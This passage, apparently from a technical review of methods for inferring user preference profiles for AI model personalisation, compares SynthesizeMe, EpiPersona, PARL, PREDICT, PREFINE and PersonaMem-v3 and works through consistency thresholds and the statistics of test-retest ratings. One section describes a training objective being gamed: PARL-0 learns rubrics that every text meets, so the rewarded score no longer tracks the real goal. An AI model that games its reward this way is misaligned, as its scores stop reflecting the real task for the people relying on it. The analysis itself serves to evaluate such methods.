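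PRISM is the closest of the six to an assistant's task, but its results are the hardest to interpret. The profiles appear to contain more than twice as much information as the examples, which is possible because the encoder may extract information that the weaker decoder does not. However, the losses have margins of error of 0.004 to 0.008, so the whole effect could be close to zero.

Profiles are also less efficient than "70% preserved" suggests. On OpinionQA, four examples gave the decoder 0.081 nats and eight gave it 0.117, the same as a profile. On the hate speech and toxicity data, a profile helped more than four examples but less than eight. Yet the encoder could read every rating set aside for it, which on DICES must have been about 200 per rater on average. A developer with room for ten examples in a prompt would probably get better predictions from them than from a profile, so the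 reason to use a profile is that people can read it.

A fluent profile can even do harm. On DICES, profiles written by two smaller encoders made predictions slightly worse than having no profile.

The trained decoders were well calibrated, so answers they gave a 70% chance were correct about 70% of the time. Models that hadn't been trained on the dataset were less well calibrated, so an ordinary assistant with a profile in its prompt may be much too sure of what the user wants. Calibration measures only the predicted answers, so a decoder could be right to give a blunt reply a 70% chance even if the profile is wrong about why the user would choose it.

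### Does a predictive profile name the rater's values?

There is good evidence that the decoder uses the words in their ordinary sense. Sorensen and colleagues picked pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions. On the question of refusing a vaccine, for example, one profile was about the collective good and the other about individual liberty. When asked to match each profile to its predictions, Gemini succeeded in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. So a user who edits a profile can expect the predictions to change in a sensible direction.

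But good predictions don't show that the rater holds the values in the profile. Sorensen and colleagues also tested shared profiles. They drew 100 profiles at random, selected the eight that worked best as a group, and assigned each rater the one that best fitted their ratings. On DICES, these shared profiles kept 93% of the information in the examples, compared with 71% for profiles written for each rater. On OpinionQA, the figures were 77% and 74%. If someone else's profile predicts a person's answers as well as their own does, good predictions don't prove that a profile captures the person's reasons.

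Testing a profile by its predictions also leaves many of its lines unchecked. One of the shared DICES profiles includes "General optimism or positivity", although the raters had only judged whether conversations were toxic. The encoder's instructions encourage such additions by requesting general beliefs that could apply to other situations and stating, "It is okay to be speculative as long as you are exhaustive". A wrong guess about optimism does no harm in the experiment, because the decoder can learn to ignore it. But an assistant helping someone plan for redundancy might let the same line influence its advice.

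ValuePrism allows a partial check because the true value behind each set of ratings is known. The true description gave the decoder 0.358 nats of information, and the inferred profile gave it 0.286. The encoder therefore recovered much of the useful information, even where a single value explained all the ratings, which is seldom true for real people.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several values may support the same ratings, and that the encoder may then pick one arbitrarily. They suggest letting people edit their profiles, and compare this to John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgments until they fit together. On Frankfurt's or Watson's view, this editing could turn a guess into a value, because the user would have considered the guess and agreed with it.

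### Checking an explanation before using it

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, try to discard bad explanations before anything goes into the profile. Their method works from about 5 to 15 preference pairs per user:

1. A language model looks at a pair without being told which reply the user chose. It explains which one the user might prefer and why, then makes a prediction. The method throws out explanations that led to a wrong prediction.
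2. It repeats this ten times on random subsets of the user's pairs, and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some other choices by the same user.
3. A model turns that set into a persona, which is a short description of the user.
4. With the persona in the prompt, the method searches in the same way for the past pairs that are most useful as examples.

The check tests whether a description predicts the user's choices, not whether it gives the right reason for them. In the running example, there were six pairs in which the user chose the reply that was both shorter and blunter. "This user wants brevity" and "this user wants frankness" would both pass the check on all six.

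There is also very little data to check against. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, had a median of seven pairs in this study, and the method sets aside about a fifth of a user's conversations for the check, which is only one or two pairs. If ten sets of explanations each predicted two choices at random, the probability that at least one set got both right would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%.

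Ryan and colleagues tested the result by giving it to a language model that had to predict the user's later choices. They used difficult pairs from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, leaving out those where five AI judges all agreed with the user. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, accuracy was:

| Information given to the judge | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
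| Persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The examples account for the whole improvement, and the persona adds nothing. Personas may still be of some use, because the margins of error are about 4 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.25 on PRISM, and a smaller judge gained a few points from personas on Chatbot Arena. A shared model reached 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding personas to it raised each figure by less than a point, which is within the margin of error.

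Ryan and colleagues also tested the personas against the sentence or two that each PRISM participant had written about what they wanted from an assistant. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify whether a persona and a statement seemed to come from the same person. It matched 56.1% of true pairs, but also 46% to 47% of random ones. The personas contain some information specific to the user, but much of their apparent accuracy comes from descriptions that would suit almost anyone.

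### What justifies calling a preference stable

*EpiPersona* tries to separate a user's lasting preferences from those specific to one conversation. A language model compares a chosen reply with the rejected one and represents the stable preference behind the choice as a list of numbers. The method replaces these numbers with the nearest entry in a shared codebook, which has 256 entries for PRISM and 64 for Chatbot Arena. Finally, a model combines the user's entries with the current conversation to either describe what the user will want in that conversation or score the candidate replies.

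The instructions define a stable preference as one that carries over between conversations and is unlikely to change, but the model has to identify it from a single choice. One choice can't show whether a preference lasts, so the model can only classify it by whether it resembles preferences that usually do. The written descriptions used in training have the same limitation, because another language model produced them by sorting the preferences in each individual choice into stable and situational ones.

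Those categories don't separate the cases cleanly either. Style counts as situational, so a preference for concise text should too. But the paper's introduction describes one person who likes concise replies at work and another who likes them while shopping, and attributes both preferences to an enduring "efficiency-driven persona". A single click by the user with the ten pairs could therefore produce both a situational entry ("concise") and a stable one ("efficient").

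The best evidence for the method is its accuracy on unfamiliar conversations. When the new conversation was unlike the user's earlier ones, accuracy fell by 4.3 points, compared with 17.8 and 14.4 points for two methods that summarise users in text, one of them SynthesizeMe. So the codebook seems to capture something that carries over between topics. Stable preferences should do this, but temporary ones can too, since a user who is in a hurry all week will want short replies on every topic. Showing that a preference lasts requires testing it again after the user's circumstances have changed.

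The overall gains are modest. With descriptions from EpiPersona, a language model judge correctly predicted 59.4% of choices on PRISM, compared with 56.3% without information about the user and 57.5% with the best competing method. The version that scores replies directly reached 60.2% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 58.5% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Ryan and colleagues' shared model had already scored higher on the same test choices, with 61.7% at 3 billion parameters and 64.3% at 8 billion, though it had more training data.

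### Three profiles for the same ten choices

Here are three profiles that a language model might write for the user with the ten pairs:

- "Prefers shorter replies."
- "Doesn't want their time wasted."
- "Values honesty over comfort, and sees padding as evasion."

Each profile predicts the shorter reply in all ten pairs. They get the same eight choices right and the same two wrong, so no statistical measure of fit can rank them. The clause about padding is there to make the honesty profile fit. Without it, the profile would predict the blunter reply every time and match only seven choices, because the user twice chose a shorter reply over a blunter one. A model explaining a whole history can nearly always add a clause like this.

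The profiles disagree as soon as the cases change:

| New case | Shorter replies | Time | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short answer that will need two follow-up questions, or a longer one that settles the matter | Short | Longer | No clear prediction |
| A short, encouraging review of a business plan, or a long one that explains a fatal flaw | Short | Long, if the plan would otherwise waste months | Long |
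| Two equally long drafts of feedback to a nervous colleague, one gentle and one harsh | No prediction | No prediction | Harsh |

In the last case, the honesty profile would lead the assistant to be harsh to a third person, based on ten choices that had nothing to do with colleagues. With the length profile, the assistant would use other considerations to decide.

### Writing no more than the evidence supports

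All three profiles imply that the user tends to pick the shorter reply in comparisons like these ten, so that statement is at least as probable as the three profiles combined. If the profiles were equally likely and the only possibilities, the statement would be certain, while the honesty profile would have a probability of one-third. This suggests recording what all the explanations that still fit have in common, and storing anything further as a guess.

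Even "prefers shorter replies" goes beyond the evidence if the user may have been on a phone. An entry limited to the evidence would read "Chose the shorter reply in 8 of 10 comparisons; it was also the blunter one in most of them; device unknown." The user can check this entry, and a later model can reinterpret it.

A broader description should replace a narrow one only after it has correctly predicted choices that the narrow one got wrong. For example, suppose a user would pick a long, critical review of their business plan 80% of the time if they valued honesty, and 20% of the time if they only liked short text. Each such pick multiplies the odds in favour of honesty by four, so three in a row multiply them by 64. That would justify writing "prefers frank reviews of their plans, even long ones". It wouldn't justify assuming that the user wants to give a colleague harsh feedback, because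 these choices didn't test that.

How far to extend a preference is partly a matter of judgment. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes bullet points in work emails. It accepts an outline for a meeting summary as a reasonable extension, but not the conclusion that the user is impatient and wants blunt replies in casual chat. Yet under its instructions for generating new preferences, it is rational to infer that someone who likes home-cooked food and hiking prefers eco-friendly cleaning products. A meeting summary is the same kind of writing as a work email, for the same kind of reader, but only a stereotype of hikers connects hiking to cleaning products. Concrete criteria like Qiu and colleagues' rubrics leave less room for such stereotypes than descriptions of character do.

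An assistant following the rule still has to answer the next question before it has proof, but it can act on a guess without recording it as a fact. The prompts in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) list several candidate profiles with a probability for each, and ask the model for the one question that would best reveal the user's preferences. Another version gives each preference its own probability, which suits the user with the ten pairs better because they may both like short text and value frankness.

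## Keeping only preferences that recur: consistency thresholds

A system can test a guess about a user by checking it against more of the user's history. A consistency threshold is the share or amount of past evidence that must support an inferred preference before the system keeps it. When the threshold is a share, its symbol is τ (tau).

The user with the ten pairs picked the shorter reply eight times and the blunter one seven times. With τ at 0.7, a system would record both preferences. At 0.8 it would record only the one for short replies, and at 1.0 it would record neither. A developer who sets τ without a reason is therefore partly deciding which preferences the system records from the same choices.

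### How PARL finds and checks rubrics

Qiu and colleagues apply a threshold to people's own writing. Their method, Preference-Aware Rubric Learning (PARL), dates from May 2026 and has three steps:

1. A language model, the generator, reads up to ten of a person's most recent texts, such as product reviews, and writes ten candidate rubrics.
2. A language model judges whether each text meets each rubric.
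3. PARL keeps a rubric if the share of texts that meet it is at least τ.

In symbols, PARL keeps rubric r if

(number of texts that meet r) / (number of texts checked) ≥ τ

The generator's instructions call for narrow yes-or-no rubrics that describe how the person writes, whatever the subject. For one film reviewer, the rubrics included casual language with many contractions, loosely joined sentences, and a tendency to judge films by their pacing, entertainment value and suitability for families. These writing habits may not match what the person wants to read.

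Qiu and colleagues give 1.0 as an example of a strict threshold, at which a single exception among ten texts removes the rubric. They don't compare results at different values of τ, so their experiments don't show whether 1.0 works better than 0.8 or 0.9.

The check can remove nearly all of the generated rubrics. On Amazon reviews, an untrained 8-billion-parameter generator averaged only 0.7 surviving rubrics per person, and about half of the reviewers had none. An untrained 235-billion-parameter model averaged 1.8. After PARL's training, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 4.0, and over 99% of reviewers had at least one.

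### Training the generator against imitations

All ten texts can meet a rubric only because almost any text would. PARL's training therefore rewards rubrics that the person's own writing meets and imitations don't.

For each person, training sets aside one text that isn't among the ten. Five methods then write their own versions of it. One is an ordinary model that knows nothing about the person, and others have been trained on people's past texts. Each version gets a score S, which is the judge's probability that it meets a rubric, averaged over the surviving rubrics. The main version of PARL uses the reward

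reward = 10 × C × S(own text) × Π σ(20 × (S(own text) − S(imitation)))

where Π multiplies the results for the five imitations. The factor C is 0 if no rubric survived the consistency check, 0.5 if one did, and 1 if two or more did.

Suppose the person's text scores 0.95 and all five imitations score 0.85. Each gap of 0.10 gives a term of σ(2) = 0.88, and the product of the five terms is 0.53. If the imitations also score 0.95, each term is 0.5 and the product is 0.03. A modest gap therefore multiplies the reward by about 17. Training samples five sets of rubrics for each person and makes the sets with above-average rewards more probable.

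Qiu and colleagues also trained a version without this contrast, PARL-0, whose reward depended only on how the person's own text scored. The easiest way to score well is to write rubrics that everybody meets. On Amazon, all ten of PARL-0's rubrics survived for every reviewer. The reviewers' own texts always met them, but so did reviews by the model that had no information about the reviewer. On Reddit, some imitations met the rubrics more often (98.5%) than the real posts did (95.4%).

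Rewarding the number of surviving rubrics caused a milder form of the same problem. When full reward required ten survivors instead of two, the average number of survivors on Amazon rose from 4.0 to 6.6, but the best imitation then passed slightly more often than the person's own text.

### What the Amazon results show

The Amazon test covered 2,242 people who reviewed books, films and television. Qiu and colleagues used each person's newest review as the test, and a review passed only if it met all of that person's rubrics. People's own reviews passed 93.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best imitation and 27.2% for reviews by the ordinary model.

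The margin is only 2.6 percentage points, possibly because the best imitator was very good, since a perfect imitation would pass as often as the original. That imitator had learned from people's past reviews and was then rewarded for matching the wording of the real ones. Imitators that PARL hadn't trained against passed at most 86.7% of the time, which suggests that the rubrics weren't just tuned to catch particular imitators.

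Without the consistency check, the margin fell from 2.6 points to 1.1. This is the paper's most direct evidence for filtering, but the two versions must have differed in more than a final filter, probably in training. The share of people with at least one usable rubric also fell, from 99.3% to 90.5%, and switching off a filter at the end couldn't have left more people without rubrics. The two versions also covered somewhat different people.

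More past texts helped. The last column below gives the chance that a habit present in 90% of a person's texts would appear in every text checked. This column is a calculation, not a result from the paper.

| Past reviews | Margin over the best imitation | People with at least one rubric | Chance that a 90% habit passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.8 points | 81.1% | No check |
| 2 | −0.7 | 91.3% | 0.81 |
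| 5 | 0.2 | 96.7% | 0.59 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 99.1% | 0.43 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 99.3% | 0.35 |

A longer history gives the generator more evidence, but under a strict threshold it also makes the check harder to pass, because a preference must hold across more texts. The share of people with a usable rubric still rose as histories grew, probably because the generator became better at finding consistent habits. The rubrics hardly distinguished people from their imitators until they were based on about eight texts, so someone who has written only two or three would need a different method.

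### How many real habits a threshold removes

If a person shows a habit in a fixed share q of their texts, independently from one text to the next, the probability that it appears in all n texts is qⁿ. With ten texts, this probability is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 for a habit present in 90% of texts and about 0.11 for one present in 80%. The strict setting, which requires a habit to appear in all ten texts, therefore discards about two-thirds of the habits that people show in 90% of their texts.

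If the threshold allows exceptions, the probability of passing is the sum over every result that is good enough:

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k from τn to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts out of n. For ten texts, this gives:

| True rate of the habit | At least 7 of 10 | At least 8 of 10 | At least 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
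| 80% | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 50% (a coin flip) | 0.17 | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

A threshold of eight out of ten keeps 93% of the habits a user follows 90% of the time and lets through only about one coin-flip pattern in eighteen. That is a much better balance for most purposes, as long as the system is testing a single pattern chosen in advance.

Even a perfect record leaves a lot of uncertainty. After ten passes out of ten, the 95% lower confidence bound on the true rate is 74% (the solution of q¹⁰ = 0.05), so someone who breaks the pattern in one text out of four could still have a perfect record. After eight passes out of ten, the lower bound is 49%.

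PARL's surviving rubrics were more consistent than this bound suggests. On Amazon, a person's newest review met a given rubric of theirs 97.7% of the time on average, and on Reddit the figure was 95.4%. Most of those rubrics must describe habits that people follow well over 74% of the time, though some could still have survived by chance.

The calculation also treats the ten texts as independent evidence. Ten reviews of one television series written in the same week may share a mood or a template, and so provide less evidence than ten independent texts. PARL uses the most recent texts, which makes this kind of overlap more likely.

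### Judge errors, long lists of candidates and reused texts

The judge can be wrong too. Suppose it is right 95% of the time, whether or not a text meets the rubric. A habit present in every text then passes all ten checks with a probability of 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60. For a habit present in 90% of texts, the judge marks 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of texts as meeting the rubric, so the probability of passing all ten checks falls from 0.35 with a perfect judge to 0.22. If the threshold is eight out of ten, the two habits pass with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.85.

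A lenient judge makes the opposite mistake. Suppose it always detects a feature that is present, but also detects it in 30% of the texts that lack it. A feature that is present in half of a user's texts will then seem to appear in 65% of them, and its chance of reaching at least eight out of ten rises from 0.055 to 0.26. Qiu and colleagues don't report their judge's error rate. Checking more texts won't necessarily reveal the problem, because a judge that wrongly detects "conversational tone" in one text will probably do so in the others. A developer would need people to check a sample of the judgments.

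If we test ten unrelated patterns that each hold half the time by chance, the probability that at least one holds in eight or more of ten cases is 43%. The probability that at least one holds in all ten is about 1%, so requiring ten out of ten looks safe.

But the generator searched more patterns than the ten it listed, because it read the texts first and wrote down only what it found. Suppose it could have found any of 1,000 independent patterns, each with a 50% chance of appearing in any given text. About 55 of them would appear in at least eight of the ten texts by luck, and there is a 62% chance that at least one would appear in all ten.

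PARL then checks each rubric on the same texts that the generator used to write it. PARL also instructs the generator to write only rubrics that all those texts meet. A generator that followed this instruction perfectly would produce rubrics that always passed, including any that described patterns found in the texts by chance. The check therefore catches only rubrics that misread the texts.

A simple remedy is to write the rubrics from five texts and check them on five others. A coin-flip pattern, one that appears in any given text with probability 0.5, has only a 3% chance of appearing in all five of the second set, no matter how many patterns the generator considered. The drawback is that only five texts are left for the test. A habit that shows up in 90% of the user's texts passes all five checks with probability 0.59. Allowing one exception raises this to 0.92, but a coin-flip pattern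 then passes with probability 0.19.

People's newest reviews were not used to write the rubrics, so the high pass rates on those reviews suggest that reuse did limited harm in PARL's experiments. However, these rates are averages over thousands of rubrics, so they can't show which of one user's four rubrics is the coincidence, while a fresh check on that user's texts could.

### A habit can recur because everyone has it

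Suppose 90% of all product reviews give an overall opinion of the product. Then 35% of users who are no different from the average would give one in all ten of their reviews. A user with a specific habit of giving overall opinions would do so in all ten with a probability of at most 1, so this record is at most 1/0.35, or 2.9, times as likely for that user as for an average one. A modeller who initially saw a 10% chance that the habit was specific to the user should now raise that to at most 24%.

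The same ten passes mean much more when the habit is less common:

| Share of all texts that meet the rubric | Most that ten passes can favour "specific to this user" |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.9 to 1 |
| 70% | 35 to 1 |
| 50% | 1,024 to 1 |

PARL's training deals with part of this problem, because a rubric that every text meets can't separate a person from an imitator. But the imitators are machines, so a rubric about frequent contractions might distinguish a person from a formal AI model and still fit half of all human reviewers. To find out whether a rubric is specific to one person, a modeller has to test it against other people or see whether it improves on a shared model.

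Whether a preference needs to be distinctive depends on what the profile is for. PARL is meant to measure whether a text sounds like one particular person, so it makes sense to leave out what everyone has in common. But a user's values can include ones that nearly everybody shares, such as wanting accurate information about their medication. A system that kept only distinctive preferences would leave that value out of the profile, which is harmless only if the shared model already provides for it.

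### Other ways to count support

#### Scoring contradiction separately from silence

*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, treats missing evidence more carefully than PARL's yes-or-no check. A language model infers writing preferences by comparing its own draft with the user's version, then rates how well each relevant past example supports each preference, from −2 (strongly contradicts) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (strongly confirms). The method drops a preference if its mean score is below 0.25, but only after checking it against at least two examples. In a simpler task, where an agent collected coloured shapes in a grid, the minimum was three.

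Suppose a user strongly confirms a liking for emojis in one email, and four other emails are neutral. The mean score is 2/5 = 0.4, so the preference is kept. If one of the four strongly contradicts it instead, the mean is 0 and the preference is dropped. Under PARL's rule, if only one text in five met a rubric, the rubric would fail at any τ above 0.2, even if the other four texts gave the person no occasion to show the habit.

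The minimum of two examples keeps one odd judgment by the language model from removing a correct preference. The system can still use a preference inferred from a single example.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also split compound preferences into parts before checking them, because a compound preference is less likely to pass than each part alone. With PARL's numbers, if a person uses emojis in 90% of texts and conditional phrasing in 90%, independently, both appear in 81%. A compound rubric would then pass ten checks out of ten with probability 0.12, while each part alone would pass with probability 0.35.

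The tests used GPT-4o with fixed preferences in place of human writers, so the threshold may be too strict or too lenient for real users.

#### Requiring support from different kinds of choice

Ten cheap restaurant bookings might show that a user likes to save money, or that they like a certain kind of food. If the same user also flies economy and rents small cars, the first explanation becomes more likely. Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026) built a benchmark on this idea in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*. It covers tool calls, the instructions an assistant sends to other software, for example to search for flights.

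One benchmark assigns a user a preference only if the user's calls to at least two functions, such as restaurant search and car rental, consistently express it. The benchmark also includes other sessions, some of which contradict the preference, but the supporting calls always outnumber the opposing ones.

Requiring a preference to appear in two kinds of choice is a better test for a value than counting repetitions, because a value should apply across different kinds of case. A preference that passes may still not be a value, since an employer's travel policy could also lead a user to book both cheap hotels and economy flights.

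The two-function rule defines the right answers in the benchmark, but Yoon and colleagues' method, PREFINE, has no numerical threshold. After each session, one model proposes a description of the user's preference, and a verifier compares it with the whole record so far. The verifier checks whether the evidence supports the description and whether the description is suitably general, can guide a tool call, and holds over time. If the description fails, the verifier outputs the reasons and the model revises the description, up to five times.

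The table shows how well three language models filled in details that the user had left out, such as the class of a flight. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missing and wrong details.

| Information given to the assistant | F1 when the request gave no details |
|---|---|
| Full history | 29.7 |
| Description without a check | 21.5 |
| Description revised up to five times without a check | 13.4 |
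| Description checked and revised up to five times | 57.9 |

Revising the descriptions without a check made them worse, while checking them against the record scored nearly twice as high as using the full history. This is stronger evidence for verification than PARL's difference of 1.5 points. But the verifier also gave advice about how general a description should be, so recurrence may account for only part of the gain. Yoon and colleagues also assembled their users from existing dialogues so that each had a persistent, dominant preference, and checking the record works best for such users. Even so, the final description captured none of the labelled preferences for 17% of the histories.

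#### Adding up points

Social media histories are long enough to allow thresholds on the amount of evidence instead of its share. *PersonaMem-v3*, a benchmark that Jiang, Yuan and colleagues released in August 2026, has 200 users and more than a million events. A language model suggests up to three possible preferences for an event, and later events add points to each. An explicit event, such as a like or a comment, adds 1 point, and an implicit one, such as watching a video almost to the end, adds 0.5.

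A candidate needs 20 points from explicit evidence, or 50 from implicit evidence, to enter the profile as a lasting preference. Since implicit events earn half a point, that means 20 likes or 100 long views. The user with the ten pairs could never reach 20 points. A short-term interest needs only 3 points, which is three likes or six long views. Contradictory evidence weakens a candidate, and the model must also have been fairly confident in it at the start. Jiang and colleagues say they found these thresholds empirically for their dataset, so there is no reason to expect them to suit another.

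Someone who uses the app more will reach a fixed number of points more easily. The benchmark has about 5,000 events per user, and nearly 64% are skipped posts, which leaves about 1,800. If football makes up 6% of the feed and a user watches posts regardless of subject, they will watch about 108 football posts in the month, enough to be assigned a "lasting preference" for football that they don't have. Six views are far easier to reach by accident. Counting skipped football posts would help correct this, but Jiang and colleagues use skips only when many similar ones occur close together, because a user may skip a post for reasons unrelated to its subject.

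The records cover only 30 days, so they can show a "lasting" preference persisting for a month at most. The points also count events rather than days, so a keen user could build up support for a new hobby by watching 100 videos about it in one long weekend. A rule for identifying lasting preferences would work better if it required support from several separate weeks.

Recurrence in this data is also not reliable evidence of one person's consistency. To protect privacy, the source dataset pooled the histories of about ten people with overlapping interests and drew artificial users from each pool. Suppose one of the ten watched 1,000 gardening videos and the others watched none. An artificial user who received a random tenth of the pool would have about 100 of them, enough to pass the threshold. Every similar draw from the pool would be recorded as having the same preference, though only one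 of the ten people watched gardening videos.

#### How the rules compare

| Rule | What counts as support | What a preference needs | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Texts that meet the rubric | A share of at least τ | Every text that doesn't meet it |
| Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues | Examples scored from −2 to +2 | A mean of at least 0.25, once there are two or three examples | Contradictions lower the mean more than silence does |
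| Yoon and colleagues, for labelling users | Tool calls that express the preference | At least two functions, and more support than opposition | Opposing calls |
| Jiang and colleagues | Explicit and implicit events | 20 or 50 points if lasting, 3 if short-term | Contradictions, and skips that cluster |

None of these rules measures retest agreement, because a history seldom contains the same choice twice.

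### Exceptions and changes of mind

Strict thresholds favour small habits over values. Someone who values frankness may still be gentle with a grieving friend, and at τ = 1.0 that one choice removes frankness from their profile. A habit of putting a full stop after every heading would stay, because the same person may never have a reason to break it.

Preferences that depend on context cause a similar problem. Suppose a user prefers short replies on a phone and long ones at a desk, and eight of their ten choices came from the phone. "Prefers short replies" fits only eight of the ten choices, so it fails the strict test. "Prefers short replies on a phone" fits all eight choices it applies to, but it passes only if the system leaves the two desk choices out of the count. The condition then needs testing on new choices, like any clause added to make a profile fit.

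A threshold also delays updates to a profile when someone's preferences change. Suppose a system looks at the last ten recipe requests from the man who gave up meat, with τ = 0.8. His preference for meat leaves the profile after three vegetarian requests, and the vegetarian one enters after eight. From the third request to the seventh, the profile contains neither. With τ = 1.0, the old preference disappears after one request and the new one needs all ten. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that PARL treats preferences as fixed. The man's message that he has stopped eating meat should override any count.

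### Setting a threshold from the costs of error

A developer can make two mistakes with a candidate preference, which are to keep a false one or to drop a real one. Call the cost of keeping a false one F and the cost of dropping a real one M. If P is the probability that the preference is real, keeping it costs F(1 − P) on average and dropping it costs M × P. The developer should keep it when

P > F / (F + M)

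The rest of the work is estimating P:

1. Write the rubric first, then choose n texts or choices that had no part in suggesting it, preferably from different tasks and weeks.
2. Estimate q₀, the rate at which people in general meet the rubric.
3. Choose q₁, the rate at which someone with the preference would meet it. This should be below 100%, because people make exceptions.
4. Have people check a sample of the judge's decisions, and adjust both rates for its errors.
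5. Estimate what share of candidates turn out to be real, using users with long histories.
6. Count the passes, k, and update the odds with Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × (q₁/q₀)ᵏ × ((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose q₁ is 90%, q₀ is 50%, one candidate in five is real, and there are ten fresh checks. The odds before are 1 to 4, and the results are:

| Passes out of ten | Factor by which the odds change | Probability that the preference is real |
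|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.49 | 11% |
| 8 | 4.4 | 52% |
| 9 | 40 | 91% |
| 10 | 357 | 99% |

The right threshold depends on what the preference will affect. If it is a formatting taste that the user can see and undo with one click, a false entry might do a tenth as much harm as a missing one. P then has to exceed only 9%, so seven passes are enough. If the two errors are equally harmful, P has to exceed 50%, which takes eight passes. If the preference would make an assistant leave warnings out of medical answers, a false entry might do twenty times as much harm as a missing one. P then has to exceed 95%, which takes all ten.

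These thresholds don't change if the judge is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. They are more sensitive to the share of candidates that are real. If that share is one in twenty instead of one in five, nine passes are needed when the two kinds of error are equally bad, and even ten aren't quite enough for the medical case. The procedure can also show that counting passes won't work. If people in general meet the rubric 90% of the time and one in five candidates is real, ten passes can't raise the probability that a candidate is real above 42%, so no threshold would justify an entry when the two errors are equally bad.

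Requiring ten passes out of ten in the medical case still rejects a real preference that holds 90% of the time about two times in three. Collecting more evidence is better than lowering the standard. With twenty fresh checks and the same error weights and rates, the threshold is 17 passes, which a 90% preference reaches with probability 0.87 and a coin-flip pattern with probability 0.001. If the user's history doesn't contain twenty suitable choices, the assistant can keep giving the warnings and ask the user.

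## Separating lasting preferences from noise by asking again

A consistency threshold is based on how many different texts or choices fit a pattern. It doesn't show how many of those choices the user would have made differently on another day. To find that out, a developer has to ask the user some of the same questions again.

### The four parts of a rating

Suppose users rate an assistant's replies from 1 to 7, and come back later to rate the same replies again. User u's rating of reply i in session t has a baseline and four parts:

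rating = μ + a_i + b_u + c_ui + e_uit

- μ is the average of all ratings.
- a_i is the reply's general appeal, or how much better than average people find it.
- b_u is the user's general leniency, or how much higher than other people this user rates everything.
- c_ui is the user's particular response to this reply, which neither its general appeal nor the user's leniency explains.
- e_uit is occasion noise, which differs from one session to the next.

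Suppose the average rating is 4, people rate this reply one point above average, and this user rates half a point lower than most. We would expect a rating of 4.5. If the user gives a 6, the extra 1.5 points may come from a particular liking for the reply (c) or from noise, such as a good mood (e). A single rating contains only the sum c + e, so both explanations fit equally well. Adding more users or more replies doesn't help, because every new rating brings a new c and a new e.

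A second rating of the same reply has the same c but a new e. If the noise in one session is unrelated to the noise in the other, and to the user's lasting responses, then

variance of the leftovers = Var(c) + Var(e)

covariance between the two sessions' leftovers = Var(c)

Suppose the leftovers have a variance of 1.0 and a covariance between sessions of 0.4. Lasting responses then account for 0.4 of the variance and noise for the other 0.6. If the user's first rating is 1.5 points above expectation, the modeller should estimate the lasting liking at only 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 points. If the second rating is also 1.5 points above expectation, the estimate rises to about 0.86.

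Leniency is harder to interpret, because a user who gives low ratings may dislike the replies or may just use the low end of the scale. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* also notes this ambiguity. Leniency doesn't affect a user's choice between two replies, because it shifts both ratings by the same amount.

### How much private taste comes back a week later

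Psychologists studying beauty faced the same problem. Many inferred from the high reliability of average ratings that people largely agree about which faces are attractive. *Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006) objected that averages become reliable whenever there are enough raters. With 80 raters whose ratings correlate at only 0.10, the averages still reach a reliability of 0.90. Low agreement between individuals doesn't prove that tastes differ, either. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.40, and each person's ratings also correlate at only 0.40 with their own earlier ones, noise explains all the disagreement.

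Hönekopp therefore had 31 people rate 77 photographs of faces, then rate them all again a week later in a new order. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the same method with 95 women, who rated 100 faces and 100 abstract artworks. The table shows how the variance in ratings divided, omitting small session effects. The columns for Leder and colleagues cover the half of the women who rated by their own taste.

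| Part of the variance | Faces, Hönekopp | Faces, Leder and colleagues | Abstract art, Leder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| General appeal of the item | 34.0% | 44.7% | 15.9% |
| Rater's leniency | 12.6% | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Rater's particular response | 32.7% | 25.7% | 46.5% |
| Noise | 18.2% | 18.2% | 22.6% |
| Particular response as a share of itself plus noise | 64% | 59% | 67% |

With only one session, Hönekopp would have been unable to explain about half of the variance and might have dismissed it as noise. Nearly two-thirds of that half recurred in a second session a week later.

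People can give the same response when asked again even if it doesn't reflect what they like. Leder and colleagues told the other women to ignore their own taste and rate each item as people in general would. Responses particular to each woman still made up 38.2% of the variance for art. These women apparently had lasting and quite personal opinions about what others like.

The split also depends on which items people rate. Hönekopp found that, excluding differences in leniency, private taste made up 84% of the lasting variance in ratings of moderately attractive faces, but 35% for the most and least attractive faces. The amount of private taste was nearly the same in both cases, but the moderately attractive faces differed much less in general appeal. Similarly, a user's choice between two decent replies should reveal more about their own taste than a choice between a good reply and a bad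 one, though the decision will also be closer.

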